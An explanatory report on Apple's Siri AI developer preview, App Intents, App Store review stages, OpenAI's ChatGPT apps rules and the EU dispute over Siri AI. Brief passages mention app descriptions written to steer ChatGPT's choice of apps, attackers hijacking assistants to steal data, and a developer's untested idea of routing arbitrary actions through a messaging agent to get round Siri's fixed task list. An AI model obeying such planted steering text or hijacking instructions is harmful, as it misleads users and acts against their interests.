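# Siri AI app integrations and Apple's spring 2027 opening for App Store submissions

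## Siri AI, App Intents and how an app reaches the App Store

Siri AI is the rebuilt version of Siri, Apple's assistant for its phones, tablets, computers, watches and headsets. On 3 November 2026 Apple opened a Developer Preview, a test programme that lets any developer connect an app's own actions to Siri AI, so that people can check a delivery or place an order by asking. The preview runs in the 27.3 betas, the test versions of Apple's next operating system updates. Developers can build and try these actions now, but they cannot yet offer them to customers. Rijo (2026) reported in *Apple opens Siri AI to all developers, but apps can't ship it* that Apple will accept such apps on the App Store only from spring 2027 and has not yet published the terms and usage policies that will govern them.

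### Answering and acting

Apple (2026) announced Siri AI on 8 June 2026 as "an entirely new version of Siri", powered by Apple Intelligence, the company's name for its family of AI features. Apple released it to the public on 14 September, in beta and at first only in English. According to *Apple ships Siri AI today but not in the EU or China* (Rijo, 2026), Siri AI runs on models Apple built with Google and has four main abilities. It can search a user's own messages, emails and photos, draw on information from the web, take account of what is on the screen, and operate apps, including those from other developers.

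Operating apps differs from Siri AI's other tasks because it can do more than give the user an answer. A wrong football score misinforms the person who asked but changes nothing else. When someone asks Siri AI to text a friend through WhatsApp, another company's app has to act, and the message has gone once the app sends it. One of Apple's own examples, which Rijo retold, combines both kinds of task. A user asks what a visiting relative suggested doing. Siri AI finds a message about baking a family recipe, retrieves the recipe from an old email, and adds the ingredients to a list in the Reminders app. Siri AI only reads information until the last step, when it changes the list.

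The two jobs also make different demands on app developers. An assistant needs information it can read to answer a question, but it needs a way into the app to act. Apple's systems isolate apps from one another, so one program cannot simply call another's functions. Some AI agents get around this by looking at the screen and pressing buttons as a person would. Apple instead has developers declare in advance what their apps can do, and Siri AI works from those declarations. Until November, Siri AI could use them to handle natural-language requests only for tasks, such as sending a message, that fitted a template Apple had written (a schema).

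### Intents and entities

Developers make these declarations with App Intents, Apple's programming framework for describing an app's actions and content to the operating system. An action is an intent, and a piece of content is an entity. Apple's *Getting started with the App Intents framework* sets a minimum for each. An intent must have:

- code that performs the action;
- a result or an error, so that the system knows whether the action succeeded;
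- a declaration of the inputs, or parameters, that the action needs;
- a title and other descriptive text that Siri and other features can display.

An entity is a lightweight version of one of the app's data objects. It must have a unique identifier, properties for its key values, descriptive text, and a query, which is code the system can use to find particular instances.

Take a food-ordering app. Its developer might define an "order" entity, with the restaurant, the dishes, the date and the total as properties, and a "reorder" intent, which needs one order as its input. The developer could add a choice between delivery and collection as a further input; for short fixed lists of that sort the framework has a separate type, the app enum. Suppose that a customer with the app open says, "Get me the same curry as last Friday." In outline, this is what happens:

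1. Siri AI compares the request with the descriptions of the actions available to it and selects "reorder".
2. The action needs an order, so the system runs the app's query. The app searches its records and returns the entity for last Friday's curry.
3. The system starts the code of the "reorder" intent, with that entity as the input.
4. The app does the actual work. It checks that the restaurant is open, charges the saved card and sends the order to the kitchen.
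5. The app returns a result, such as an arrival time, or an error, and Siri AI passes this on to the customer.

The customer may see very little of the app during this process. Many intents can run in the background, and a developer can put them in an app extension, a small companion program that runs without opening the app. The developer decides whether the customer should check the order first. If so, the intent can show a snippet (a small panel inside Siri) and request confirmation there. Developers don't have to specify separately in an intent what the action costs or whether it can be reversed. Apple's *App intents* includes a component for registering actions that the user can undo and another for setting the conditions of a confirmation request, but neither is required.

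### What the system receives and what the app keeps

The food-ordering app gives the system the descriptions of "order" and "reorder", the inputs that "reorder" takes, and the properties of the orders that the query returns. The developer can also have the app add its orders to the index behind Spotlight, Apple's search feature, so that Siri AI can find them and show them with attribution to the app. If the app attaches an entity to the screen showing an order, a customer can say "reorder this" without naming the order. The app can also report actions that the customer performs by hand, which Apple calls "donating" them, and the system uses this history to make suggestions.

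The app keeps the rest, including the code that places the order, the card details, the full customer database, and any action or type of data the developer hasn't described. Apple tells developers that they decide what to make available, that they will typically create entities for only a subset of their data, and that the app's own data objects "remain the source of truth". An entity is in effect a labelled pointer to those objects, so if the curry has gone up in price since Friday, the new price in the app's records applies, even if the system still holds the old total from an earlier search.

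Keeping information inside an app does not necessarily keep it on the phone. A food-ordering app sends the order to its own servers, and the request to Siri AI also leaves the phone. In *Apple Intelligence Group Lab 11/5/26*, Gubarenko (2026) summarised what Apple engineers told developers in an online session on 5 November. When Siri AI calls one of the new custom actions, Private Cloud Compute, Apple's servers for AI requests, handles the processing, and the request includes information about the action and its inputs. These actions do not work offline in the preview. Gubarenko warns that his notes may contain inaccuracies, but Voorhees (2026), in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs*, reported the same point about Private Cloud Compute from Apple's sessions. In the example, the request for last Friday's curry therefore leaves the device, under the encryption and privacy protections that Apple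 describes for those servers, but it need not include the card number.

App Intents is older than the preview, and apps that use it are already in the App Store. According to Apple's overview of the framework, the same descriptions let people reach an app's content through Spotlight, build automations in the Shortcuts app, or set the iPhone's Action button to perform one of the app's actions. They also offer a limited way into Siri. Voorhees points out that developers' main access so far has been the App Shortcut, which ties an intent to a set phrase that includes the app's name. The food-ordering company could therefore release "reorder" today, but customers would have to say the set phrase. The version in which Siri AI picks the action out of an ordinary sentence has to wait until spring. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to "All" Developers*, quotes the developer Anders Borum, who found that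 one intent often serves both purposes well, though sometimes a developer wants a separate one for each.

### From Xcode to the public

An app can go through five stages on its way to customers. Apple inspects it at two of them, before outside testers receive it and before it goes on public sale.

**Development.** The developer writes the app in Xcode, Apple's programming tool for the Mac. Xcode signs each build by attaching a cryptographic certificate that identifies the developer. A build signed for development runs on devices that the developer has registered with Apple, usually a few phones and laptops belonging to the team. Apple does not review it. For the new Siri AI actions, the devices must also run a 27.3 beta and support Apple Intelligence.

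**Internal TestFlight.** TestFlight is Apple's service for distributing test versions. The developer uploads a build to App Store Connect, the site where companies manage their apps, and invites testers there. Internal testers are people with a role in the developer's App Store Connect account. According to the 2024 version of Apple's *Beta Testing made simple with TestFlight*, a developer could have up to 100 of them, and each build stayed active for 90 days. A build for this group needs no review, according to *TestFlight Overview*, a help page from the app-building service Thunkable.

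**External TestFlight.** The developer can also invite outside testers, up to 10,000 as of 2024, by email or through a public link. Once the developer invites any external tester, Apple requires the app to go through Beta App Review. According to Apple's help pages, the first build of a version gets a full review, but later builds of the same version might not, and Apple limits submissions to six builds in 24 hours. Testers do not receive rejected builds. An app that passes Beta App Review must still go through the main review later.

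**App Review.** When the developer considers the app finished, they submit it to App Review, where Apple checks each app and update against its App Review Guidelines. Apple's *TestFlight Overview* advises developers to keep improving and distributing test builds until they have resolved all issues, and only then to submit. Apple either approves the app or rejects it with reasons, and the developer can fix the problem and resubmit.

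**Public release.** After approval, the developer can release the app to anyone with a compatible device in the countries where it is available. Each update goes back through App Review, but an app that depends on the developer's servers can change its behavior without an update, after the reviewer has checked it. Apple knows about this weakness and revised its guidelines on 16 October 2026, partly to act against deceptive review practices. Mendes (2026) wrote of "bait-and-switch" apps in *Apple's new App Store rules crack down on AI nudification*.

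*Apple Opens Siri AI App Integrations to All Developers* (Levytam, 2026) reports that internal testing is available now in the preview and that App Store submissions open in spring. If internal testing, which Apple does not review, is the only option so far, then no App Store reviewer has yet had to decide whether a developer's custom Siri AI action is acceptable. This is an inference from the timetable, and Apple has not said it.

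Voorhees expects iOS 27.3 to ship in January, based on Apple's releases in earlier years, but apps that use the new actions must wait until spring. If so, customers' phones will be able to run the actions weeks or months before the App Store has any apps that offer them.

### Guidelines, licence agreement and entitlements

Three different instruments let Apple control what an app does, and they take effect at different points on the way to release.

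The App Review Guidelines are public rules on what an app contains, how it behaves, how it charges users and how it handles their data. App Review applies them when a developer submits an app, and usually rejects an app that breaks them or, if the app is already on sale, removes it. Apple can change the guidelines at any time, as it did in October, and an app approved under an older version has to meet the new one at its next update.

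The developer licence agreement is a contract that every company or individual accepts when joining Apple's developer programme. It sets the conditions for using Apple's tools, frameworks and services. It applies from the start, including during development and internal testing, when Apple is not reviewing the app. A developer who breaks it risks losing their membership and, with it, every app in the account.

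An entitlement is a permission in an app's signed code to use one particular capability. The operating system checks for the entitlement, and the capability does not work without it. Developers can turn on many entitlements themselves in Xcode. For others, they must apply to Apple and explain why they need them, as they do for apps that run on a car's dashboard screen through CarPlay. Apple can therefore choose who may use those features before anyone has finished building with them.

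The food-ordering app shows how the three differ. Under the guidelines, Apple could reject the app because "reorder" charges customers for something they did not expect. Under the licence agreement, Apple could forbid the company to use App Intents for certain purposes. With an entitlement, Apple could make Siri AI ignore "reorder" until the company applied for and received permission.

Rijo reports that an app needs no new entitlement to hand custom actions to Siri AI during the preview, so any developer could start on 3 November without asking Apple for permission. *Apple Just Opened Siri AI to Every App, Here's What Changes* (Quintet, 2026) reports only that terms and usage policies for Siri AI experiences are still to come. "Terms" suggests a contract and "usage policies" suggests rules of conduct, so Apple could change the licence agreement and publish a separate policy document, but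 it could also add paragraphs to the guidelines. The choice matters to developers because a new guideline would first stop an app at review, while a new contract term could restrict what they build and test well before that.

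## 2024 and 2025: earlier previews that came before release dates and rules

In November 2024, Apple gave developers an early start on a Siri feature that took almost two more years to reach the public. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, ran a similar preview in October 2025, when it let developers build apps that work inside the chatbot. It began taking submissions ten weeks later. These two cases offer some evidence on how reliable a date like "spring" is, and on whether developers can expect to see the rules before they finish building.

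### Apple's promise of June 2024

On 10 June 2024 at WWDC, its annual developer conference, Apple promised that Siri would gain "onscreen awareness", meaning it would understand what an app was displaying and could act on it. Siri would also take hundreds of new actions in and across apps, including apps from other companies. In one example from MacTech's *Apple Intelligence will power upcoming versions of Siri* (2024), a friend texts a new address and the user tells Siri to add it to the friend's contact card. According to TechRadar's *Apple officially delays the AI-infused Siri*, Apple put no exact release date in writing. It gave only a rough period, the "coming year". In Daring Fireball's *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features* (2025), that year is counted from the conference, so the features were due by about June 2025.

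By 4 November 2024, the iOS 18.2 betas gave developers early access to one part of this, an interface that let an app make its onscreen content available to Siri and Apple Intelligence. AppleInsider, a news site, listed Apple's eight examples, which included asking for a summary of an email, the conclusion of a document, an overview of a spreadsheet's data and a more creative title for a presentation. In all eight, Siri reads what is on the screen and responds with information or a suggestion. None has Siri change anything in an app, which was the more ambitious half of the June promise. AppleInsider called the beta a limited version of what Apple had promised and, citing rumours, expected the full system no earlier than iOS 18.4, in spring 2025.

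Developers were waiting for Siri itself, and the App Store does not seem to have been the obstacle. AppleInsider thought users might soon see the new onscreen features in third-party apps, and it reported no separate submission date or new rules.

In *Apple Is Delaying the ‘More Personalized Siri’ Apple Intelligence Features*, Cassinelli recalls publishing a post on 5 March 2025 about new developer interfaces that seemed to point to the more personalized Siri features arriving in iOS 18.4. Two days later, Apple announced the delay in a statement to John Gruber, who writes Daring Fireball. "It's going to take us longer than we thought," the company's spokesperson told him. Apple now expected to release the features "in the coming year".

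Apple gave no further reason in its public statement, but one leaked within a week. Willison (2025), in *Apple’s Siri Chief Calls AI Delays Ugly and Embarrassing, Promises Fixes*, quotes a report by the journalist Mark Gurman on internal Apple meetings. Walker, the head of Siri, reportedly told staff that the company had delayed the features because the technology worked properly only two-thirds to 80% of the time.

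Apple announced the promised abilities again in June 2026 as part of Siri AI, saying users would get them in beta "later this year". It released them on schedule on 14 September, 27 months after the original promise and 22 months after developers had received the onscreen interface. In March 2025, Apple had revised its estimate to "the coming year". The release was about six months late if that meant the next twelve months, but on time if it meant the calendar year 2026.

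The betas also proved a better guide to the release date than the documentation. Cassinelli had found interfaces in Apple's documentation, but they didn't indicate when the features would ship. Gruber argued that the features were already unlikely to arrive in iOS 18.4 because they were missing from the betas that developers had by then. By that test, the Siri AI preview is more reliable, since developers have been running their own custom actions in the 27.3 betas since 3 November 2026.

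### Apps inside ChatGPT

OpenAI announced apps in ChatGPT on 6 October 2025. These apps can answer requests and show interactive elements, such as a map or a playlist, within the conversation. Developers build them with the Apps SDK, a set of programming tools based on the Model Context Protocol (MCP). MCP is an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. As with Apple's intents, the model chooses among actions that the developer has described.

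According to OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT and the new Apps SDK* (2025), apps from seven partners, including Spotify, Expedia and Canva, went live on the day of the announcement for logged-in users outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI named eleven more partners for later in the year. Other developers could build an app and test it in ChatGPT's Developer Mode, but could not publish it. OpenAI said it would begin accepting submissions "later this year".

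It did so on 17 December, 72 days after the preview began and two weeks before its own deadline. OpenAI also opened a directory where users could look for apps, and said the first approved ones would appear gradually "in the new year", according to its *Developers can now submit apps to ChatGPT* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Plan for ChatGPT Super App Hobbled by Gatekeeping, Gripes* (2026) reported that ChatGPT had more than 300 app integrations by 30 March 2026. OpenAI had named only 18 partners in October, so apps from outside that group had presumably reached users within six months of the preview.

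Unlike Apple, OpenAI published a draft of its developer guidelines on the first day of the preview, so that developers would "know what to expect". The announcement listed the main points: apps had to follow OpenAI's usage policies and suit all audiences, and developers had to publish a clear privacy policy and collect only the data they needed. The December announcement repeated these points.

In October OpenAI had not yet explained how developers could make money from their apps. It updated its *App Developer Terms* on 17 December, the day submissions opened. The terms take effect when a developer first creates an app, not when they submit it. OpenAI can refuse or remove an app for any reason, though developers can appeal, and it can make material changes to the terms with 15 days' notice. After submissions opened, OpenAI's help page *Build with the Apps SDK* still directed developers to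 "draft" guidelines.

### What OpenAI required of developers

By April 2026, the submission guidelines in OpenAI's *Apps SDK* documentation prohibited apps from collecting payment card details, protected health information, government identity numbers and passwords. Apps could not request a user's precise location, and they could not ask for the full conversation or try to reconstruct it. They could return only information relevant to the request, and could include internal identifiers or logs only if the answer strictly required them.

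Apps in ChatGPT could sell physical goods but not subscriptions, digital content or credits. Customers normally had to pay on the developer's own website, because OpenAI offered its built-in payment system, Instant Checkout, only to selected partners. If the food-ordering company from the earlier example brought "reorder" to ChatGPT, the app could find last Friday's curry and prepare the order, but it would then have to send the customer to the company's site to pay. OpenAI took no fee for this, but its terms allow it to charge for submission or publication later, with reasonable notice.

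OpenAI banned apps from showing ads and from existing mainly to advertise something. It also barred developers from writing app descriptions that tell ChatGPT to prefer their app or that disparage a competitor. The model reads these descriptions when it chooses between apps, so such text would work much like an advertisement aimed at the model, and the user might never see it.

OpenAI required developers to label whether each action only reads information or changes something, whether the change could be destructive, and whether it reaches external systems or the public. ChatGPT can use these labels to decide when to stop and ask the user to confirm. OpenAI warned that wrong or missing labels were a common cause of rejection. Apple's App Intents framework, by contrast, leaves confirmation to the developer.

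The accuracy of these labels depends on the developer's judgement, and OpenAI has since tightened the definitions. Under the version of OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* in force in November 2026, an action can count as destructive even if the user can undo it. Irreversible transactions also count, so "reorder" would probably need that label if it placed a binding order. The guidelines also warn developers that a label does not replace human confirmation for irreversible operations. Since June 2026, according to OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog*, users have been able to choose whether connected apps ask permission always, before any change, or only before important changes.

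### The ChatGPT scheme in 2026

Listing apps in the directory did not ensure that people used them. Bloomberg Law's March report, based on interviews with app makers, described a "sluggish start". The apps were hard to find, and hesitant partner companies had limited what their apps could do. Instant Checkout fared worse. Modern Retail's *What went wrong with ChatGPT’s Instant Checkout* (2026) reported that month that retailers and OpenAI had turned to other solutions after "lackluster results". A retailer that had designed its ChatGPT sales around the feature would have had to change plans within about six months.

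On 9 July 2026 OpenAI replaced the app directory with a plugin directory, without affecting existing connections, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes*. A plugin can bundle several apps with skills, which are written instructions for carrying out a task. In December 2025 users had to name an app or pick it from a menu, while OpenAI experimented with other ways of bringing apps into a conversation. By late November 2026 ChatGPT automatically used installed plugins when they were relevant to a request, according to OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT*.

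The main rules stayed the same through these changes. Plugins still may not carry ads or sell digital goods, and the categories of forbidden data are the same. OpenAI has mostly added detail. For example, a plugin may now explain that a feature needs a more expensive plan, but it may not link to the page where the user would buy it. Developers also no longer have to justify each action label in writing. Instead, an automated review flags problems, and developers can appeal.

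The November guidelines forbid plugins from executing investment trades or cryptocurrency transfers, yet OpenAI's help page tells users of a plugin from Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, what to do if a trade is pending. OpenAI may have made an exception for Coinbase, in which case its published guidelines don't fully describe what it will accept.

Google has a closer technical equivalent to App Intents, called AppFunctions, which lets an Android app describe functions that an assistant such as Gemini can find and run on the device. 9to5Google reported that Google had announced it quietly in 2025 and explained it in full only in February 2026, when the Android Developers Blog (2026) still described the work as in its "early, beta stages". These dates do not show when an ordinary developer could publish an app that Gemini would use, so AppFunctions is of limited use for estimating the timing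 of a submission window.

### What the two cases can support

The dates and rules in the Apple and OpenAI cases compare as follows.

| | Apple's 2024 Siri features | OpenAI's apps in ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | 10 June 2024 | 6 October 2025 |
| Developers could start | By 4 November 2024, for onscreen content only | 6 October 2025 |
| Promised timing | Release to users in the "coming year" | Submissions "later this year" |
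| Preview to submissions | No separate submission date reported | 72 days |
| Preview to users | 22 months | Same day for seven partners; apparently under six months for others |
| Rules | No new set reported | Draft on the first day; contract updated the day submissions opened |

The causes of these two results are more useful than a count for judging whether Apple will open submissions in spring 2027. One company missed its date by more than a year and the other met its date, and two cases are too few to give a probability.

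Apple's 2025 delay happened because Siri could not perform the promised tasks reliably enough, a problem app developers could not fix. OpenAI, by contrast, already had partners' apps running in a working product in October 2025 and mainly had to open a review process and a directory. Apple's position now looks more like OpenAI's. Siri AI has been available to the public since September, the custom actions run in a beta, and the remaining publicly visible steps are the terms and the opening of submissions. A repeat of the 2025 delay is therefore less likely, but Siri AI could still prove unreliable at choosing among thousands of actions that Apple did not design, and Apple might then hold the feature back.

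Apple has also allowed itself more time, with a minimum of about four months between 3 November and the start of spring, compared with OpenAI's ten weeks. Apple has not explained the longer interval, which could reflect caution after 2025 or a larger job.

There is less evidence on rules, because only OpenAI introduced a new set. OpenAI showed that a company can publish draft rules the day a preview opens, even with the commercial terms unfinished, but Apple chose not to. OpenAI did not update its binding contract until developers who started in October had been building for ten weeks. If Apple also waits to finalize its terms, developers could see them only when the submission window opens. They would be in a weaker position than OpenAI's developers, who had a draft to work from.

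## June to October 2026: Siri AI arrives with a fixed list of app tasks

Developers could start testing Siri AI on 8 June 2026, the day Apple announced it and more than three months before the public release. They soon found that it would act on ordinary requests in their apps only if the task was on a list Apple had drawn up.

### How a schema works

Every task on Apple's list has a schema, a template that fixes what the task means and what information it needs. Apple groups the schemas into domains, such as mail and calendar. Apple's *App schema domains* gives the example of an email app whose developer has written an intent for starting a new message. The developer adds a short label in front of the intent's code to link it to the `.mail.createDraft` schema. When Xcode builds the app, the label expands into code that maps the intent to the schema. The system can then use the intent to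 create a draft in that app.

Siri AI has a built-in definition of an email draft, including parts such as the recipient and subject. When a user says, "Email Anna that I'll be twenty minutes late," Siri AI works out these parts from the request and passes them to the matching intent, and the app creates the draft. Developers don't have to specify that "email Anna", "write to Anna" and "drop Anna a line" can all mean the same thing.

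Without a schema, the system has only the developer's description of an action, which may be "compose" in one email app and "new message" in another. A fixed list also means less work for Apple, which can test Siri AI on a known set of tasks and expect the results to apply, at least roughly, to every app that uses the same schemas. That may be why Apple began with schemas, though it has not said so.

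Schemas were two years old by then. Apple's *App Intents updates*, a log of changes to the framework, first mentions them in June 2024, when Apple promised the Siri features it later delayed. In November 2024 an app still needed a schema to make its onscreen content available to Siri. In June 2025 Apple added a way for apps to do this without a schema, well before it loosened the rules for letting Siri act in them.

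In June 2026 Apple also added tools for actions that take time or could go wrong. Developers can let an intent run longer in the background, report its progress, and clean up if the user cancels it. They can also specify who owns a piece of content, so that the system asks for confirmation before a destructive or sensitive action on something shared or public.

### The 13 domains

Apple sorts its domains into three groups, and Siri AI can use the actions in only one of them.

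| Group | Domains | Where the schemas work |
|---|---|---|
| Primary (13) | Audio; calendar; camera; clock; files; mail; maps; messages; notes; phone; photos; reminders; system and in-app search | Siri AI and Apple Intelligence |
| Shortcuts only (8) | Books; browser; journaling; presentation; reader; spreadsheet; whiteboard; word processor | The Shortcuts app |
| Single-purpose (2) | Assistant; visual intelligence | The iPhone's side button in Japan, for voice-based conversational apps; searches with the camera |

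Only the primary domains work with Siri, as a reply to a developer confirmed in the forum thread *Shortcut-specific domains*. The second group includes a "spreadsheet" domain, which a developer could mistake for a way to let Siri AI edit spreadsheets.

Twelve of the primary domains match kinds of app that Apple supplies with the iPhone, such as Mail, Notes and Clock. The thirteenth has two schemas, which any app that lets people search or open content can adopt, according to Apple's *App schema domain system and in-app search*. They handle requests like "Find bicycle" or "Open my screenshot.png file." The food-ordering company could therefore have let customers search its menus or open an old order through Siri AI, but there was no schema for placing an order, making a bank transfer or booking a taxi.

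### Developers ask about everything else

Apple's main lesson on the subject was a 27-minute conference video, Niemeyer's *Build intelligent Siri experiences with App Schemas* (2026). It left some developers unsure whether Siri AI could also use custom intents, which match no schema. One of them, zulfishah, posted *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27* on Apple's developer forum. This developer's app stores contacts and tags, and none of the schemas seemed to fit actions such as creating a tag or adding tags to a contact.

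Others in the thread compared Apple's documents and found them ambiguous. According to one guide, Siri AI works "better" with intents that support a known schema, which implied that it might partly work without one. Another guide, on making actions discoverable, did not mention custom intents. Apple's representative mostly directed people to the conference videos and to Q&A sessions with the engineers.

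One participant thought the videos made clear that Apple offered no supported way to connect an app to Siri AI if the app's data fitted none of the domains. The participant's example was a hiking app from Apple's sample code, built around a "trail" entity. No domain covers trails, so a user of that app could not ask Siri AI to compare routes or pick one. The participant sent Apple a formal suggestion with this example, and proposed in the thread that developers be allowed to define their own domains or that Apple's model infer a domain from a well-described entity.

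In another thread, *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, an Apple frameworks engineer told a developer with a similar problem to use App Shortcuts for intents that did not overlap with a schema domain. Divya Ravi, who signed as a senior iOS engineer, added that existing intents would keep working but that adopting schemas "unlocks the full Siri AI experience". People could stop using the memorized phrases only for actions with a schema.

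No schema covered tags or visit logs, but Ravi advised the developer to add them to the semantic index, which lets Siri AI search an app's content by meaning. A participant in zulfishah's thread reported that Apple engineers had repeatedly said in a question-and-answer session that Siri AI could discover an app's entities without a schema but could act only through intents that had one. Under those rules, Siri AI could have found last Friday's curry in the food-ordering app but could not have reordered it when asked in an ordinary sentence.

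The same participant suggested that developers could get around this by building an AI agent into the app and using the messages domain to present it to Siri AI as someone to message. The user would ask Siri AI to text the agent "reorder last Friday's curry", and the agent would place the order. The participant had not tested the idea. If it works, the fixed list of tasks limits Siri AI less than it appears to, because a text message can contain any instruction.

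A developer also asked on Apple's forum whether apps would have to pass an eligibility or review process, beyond adopting App Intents, before Siri AI could use their actions. The thread has no reply. Apple has to settle the same question in the missing terms for custom actions, which it opened for testing in November.

### The fallback: App Shortcuts

Actions without a schema were therefore available only through an App Shortcut, which customers invoke with a set phrase. If the food-ordering app were called Tiffin, its developer could register "Reorder with Tiffin", and customers could use the phrase without setting anything up.

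Besides requiring users to memorize phrases, the method limits an app to 10 intents, as the engineers explained in *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence* when answering a developer who already had more. Intents with schemas do not count towards the 10, because Siri AI finds them by meaning rather than by phrase.

Set phrases also work poorly for some requests. A developer whose app controls loudspeakers wanted users to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4". The room, setting and number can all change, so no single fixed sentence covers every request. The developer asked for the best approach, but nobody in the thread offered one.

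### The July beta and the September release

The first visible sign of Siri AI reading from other companies' apps came in early July, in the third developer beta of iOS 27. *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps* (Lovejoy, 2026) described the only examples then known, in which Siri AI used information from the car maker's app to report how much charge an electric car had left. A colleague of Lovejoy's couldn't get it to work with his own car, but two other testers could. *Siri AI can now talk to your iPhone apps* (Chawake, 2026) described it as a hint of a much bigger shift for the assistant, although the feature only retrieved information. None of the 13 domains is specifically for cars, so this example fits the engineers' reported distinction between finding content and acting on it.

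When Apple released Siri AI to the public on 14 September, few outside apps were ready. Rijo reported that two of Apple's examples worked that day: sending a text through WhatsApp and playing a title in Audible, the audiobook app. Apple listed three more as coming, which would let users draft an email in Microsoft Outlook, search for an assignment in the note-taking app Notability and add a restaurant to the travel app Tripsy.

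Most of these tasks fit the published domains well. WhatsApp's task falls under messages, Audible's under audio and Outlook's under mail, and Notability's would fit under notes or in-app search. Tripsy's has no obvious match, so Apple may have used a schema meant for something else. Having a schema also did not guarantee a quick integration. According to Apple's list, even Microsoft, which had a mail domain available, was not ready for the launch.

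### Pogue's 125 tests

David Pogue, a technology writer, tried 125 requests on the new assistant in the weeks after the release. They ranged from looking up a single stored fact ("What's my driver's license number?") to making a judgement about many messages ("What are people waiting on me for?"). *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (Pogue, 2026) repeats his verdict that the assistant is "*so* much better than you think", which is an overall impression rather than a success rate.

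In the follow-up, Pogue published his log of requests from one busy day, covering a dinner with friends and a trip to Texas. Siri AI appears to have given him what he wanted for 12 of the 14 requests he made between Wednesday evening and dinner on Thursday. It found his hotel membership number while he stood at the check-in desk. It used his photos to identify a restaurant from an earlier visit to Austin, and it found a man's former job in an email.

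Siri AI failed on two of Pogue's requests. It could not find a photo of him with Tim Cook, apparently because he had never labelled Cook in his photo library. When he asked for the nearest food, it directed him to a vending machine about 450 feet away. The location was correct, but the machine was inside a locked government building, and Siri AI did not warn him.

Pogue used his own devices and data, which makes the tests realistic but hard for others to repeat. He also chose that day to show what the assistant could do. More importantly for app developers, nearly all of the 14 requests asked for information. Siri AI clearly changed something in only two cases, when it corrected a word in his dictated text and when it sent a photo to his wife, and he doesn't mention another company's app in either. His tests are therefore good evidence that Siri AI had become useful for finding things, but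 little evidence of how reliably it acts in outside apps.

### Daily limits and a future fee

A few days before the release, Apple disclosed limits on the use of Siri AI in a footnote to an announcement about Apple Watch health features. MacTech's *There will be a daily usage limit for Siri AI* (2026) reprints the text, under which features that rely on Apple's server-side models, including Siri AI, "are subject to daily usage limits". The limits may vary with the feature, the complexity of the request, demand on the system, "system policies" and other factors. The wording does not cover requests that the device can handle by itself.

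Apple published no numbers for the limits, and iClarified's *Apple Confirms Siri AI Will Have Daily Usage Limits* (2026) noted that Apple had not said when they would begin. The footnote is in the present tense, but MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) reported that Apple also said it will introduce the limits "in the future". The limits may therefore not have been in force on 14 September, even though Apple had already announced them.

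Apple will sell expanded access later, probably through iCloud+, its paid storage subscription, but it has not given a price. MacTech wrote that the higher iCloud+ tiers would include more use, while 9to5Mac reported that most iCloud+ plans would. Apple's list of affected features also includes outside apps that use its AI models on Private Cloud Compute. The list does not cover how Apple will count requests for an outside app's actions, so Apple may have to settle that in its terms for custom actions.

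### Who could not use it

Siri AI was due to add French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish to its existing English support in October. Apple does not offer it to users under 13. *Apple ships Siri AI to EU Macs but not to EU iPhones* (Rijo, 2026) reported that it was also unavailable in China, where Apple said it was still working through regulatory requirements and gave no date.

In the European Union, people can use Siri AI on a Mac or an Apple Vision Pro headset if they set the device to a supported language. They cannot use it on an iPhone or iPad. It is also unavailable on Apple Watch, because Siri AI on the watch needs a paired iPhone that has it.

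The split is due to the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law that places special duties on companies it calls gatekeepers. These duties apply to particular products designated by the European Commission, the EU's executive body. Apple's designated products are the App Store, the Safari browser and the operating systems of the iPhone and iPad, but not the Mac's operating system. On a designated operating system, Apple must give other companies free access to the same features that its own services use.

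#### Apple's case

Apple announced the exclusion on the same day as Siri AI. According to Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026), regulators interpreted the law as requiring Apple to give rival assistants equivalent powers as soon as Siri AI launched in the EU. Those powers would include reading and sending messages, making purchases, opening files and taking actions in any app. Apple argued this would be dangerous because attackers can hijack AI systems to steal passwords and photos or alter files without the user's consent.

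Apple said it had designed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent that would let other assistants safely use the same capabilities as Siri AI. It proposed to launch Siri AI in the EU first and introduce the intermediary gradually over 18 months. According to Apple, the Commission rejected this plan and every other proposal the company made.

#### The Commission's reply

The next day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier replied that "absolutely nothing in the DMA" prevented Apple from introducing new products (Chan, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). He said Apple had asked for an 18-month exemption instead of looking for a solution that complied with the law, and that granting it would have denied every other AI agent an equal chance of being chosen by iPhone users.

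The European Commission's later *EU Citizens Q&A* says that other developers must get access to equivalent features "subject to user consent", and that Apple made no concrete proposal that would have met this requirement. It adds that an exemption could have entrenched Apple's position in a market that is still developing. It also says that gatekeepers may take security measures when they open up a system, if these are strictly necessary, proportionate and properly justified.

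#### Where they disagree

Apple and the Commission both describe a period of about 18 months in which Siri AI would have been available while its rivals waited for full access. Apple says it needed this time to open the iPhone safely, while the Commission considers it a head start that the law does not allow.

The Commission is right that the DMA does not ban Siri AI. Apple's claim that it cannot launch holds only if it could not give competitors safe access from the first day. Neither side's public statement describes the Trusted System Agent in enough detail for an outsider to judge that. Apple's description of "nearly unlimited access" without the user's continuing control is hard to reconcile with the Commission's condition that users consent. But consent does not remove the risk, because an attacker can still hijack an assistant after the user has approved it.

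The Commission's treatment of Google gives some idea of what it might accept from Apple. In April 2026 it proposed measures that would let competing AI services work with apps on Android phones as Google's Gemini does, for tasks such as sending an email or ordering food. If it applied the same standard to Apple, rival assistants would need to be able to place the curry order too.

### The position by December

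Talks continued over the summer. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, and Tim Cook held a video call on 30 June. *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported the call as constructive, but the launch stayed blocked. Apple still had no timetable by 18 August, when *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026) compared the two sides' accounts.

The exclusions still appear to be in place in December. According to Apple's news page for Apple Intelligence, Siri AI became available in more languages on 26 October. The page's latest entry, dated 13 November, is about a home device, and none of the headlines announces a launch on EU iPhones or in China, or a start date for the usage limits.

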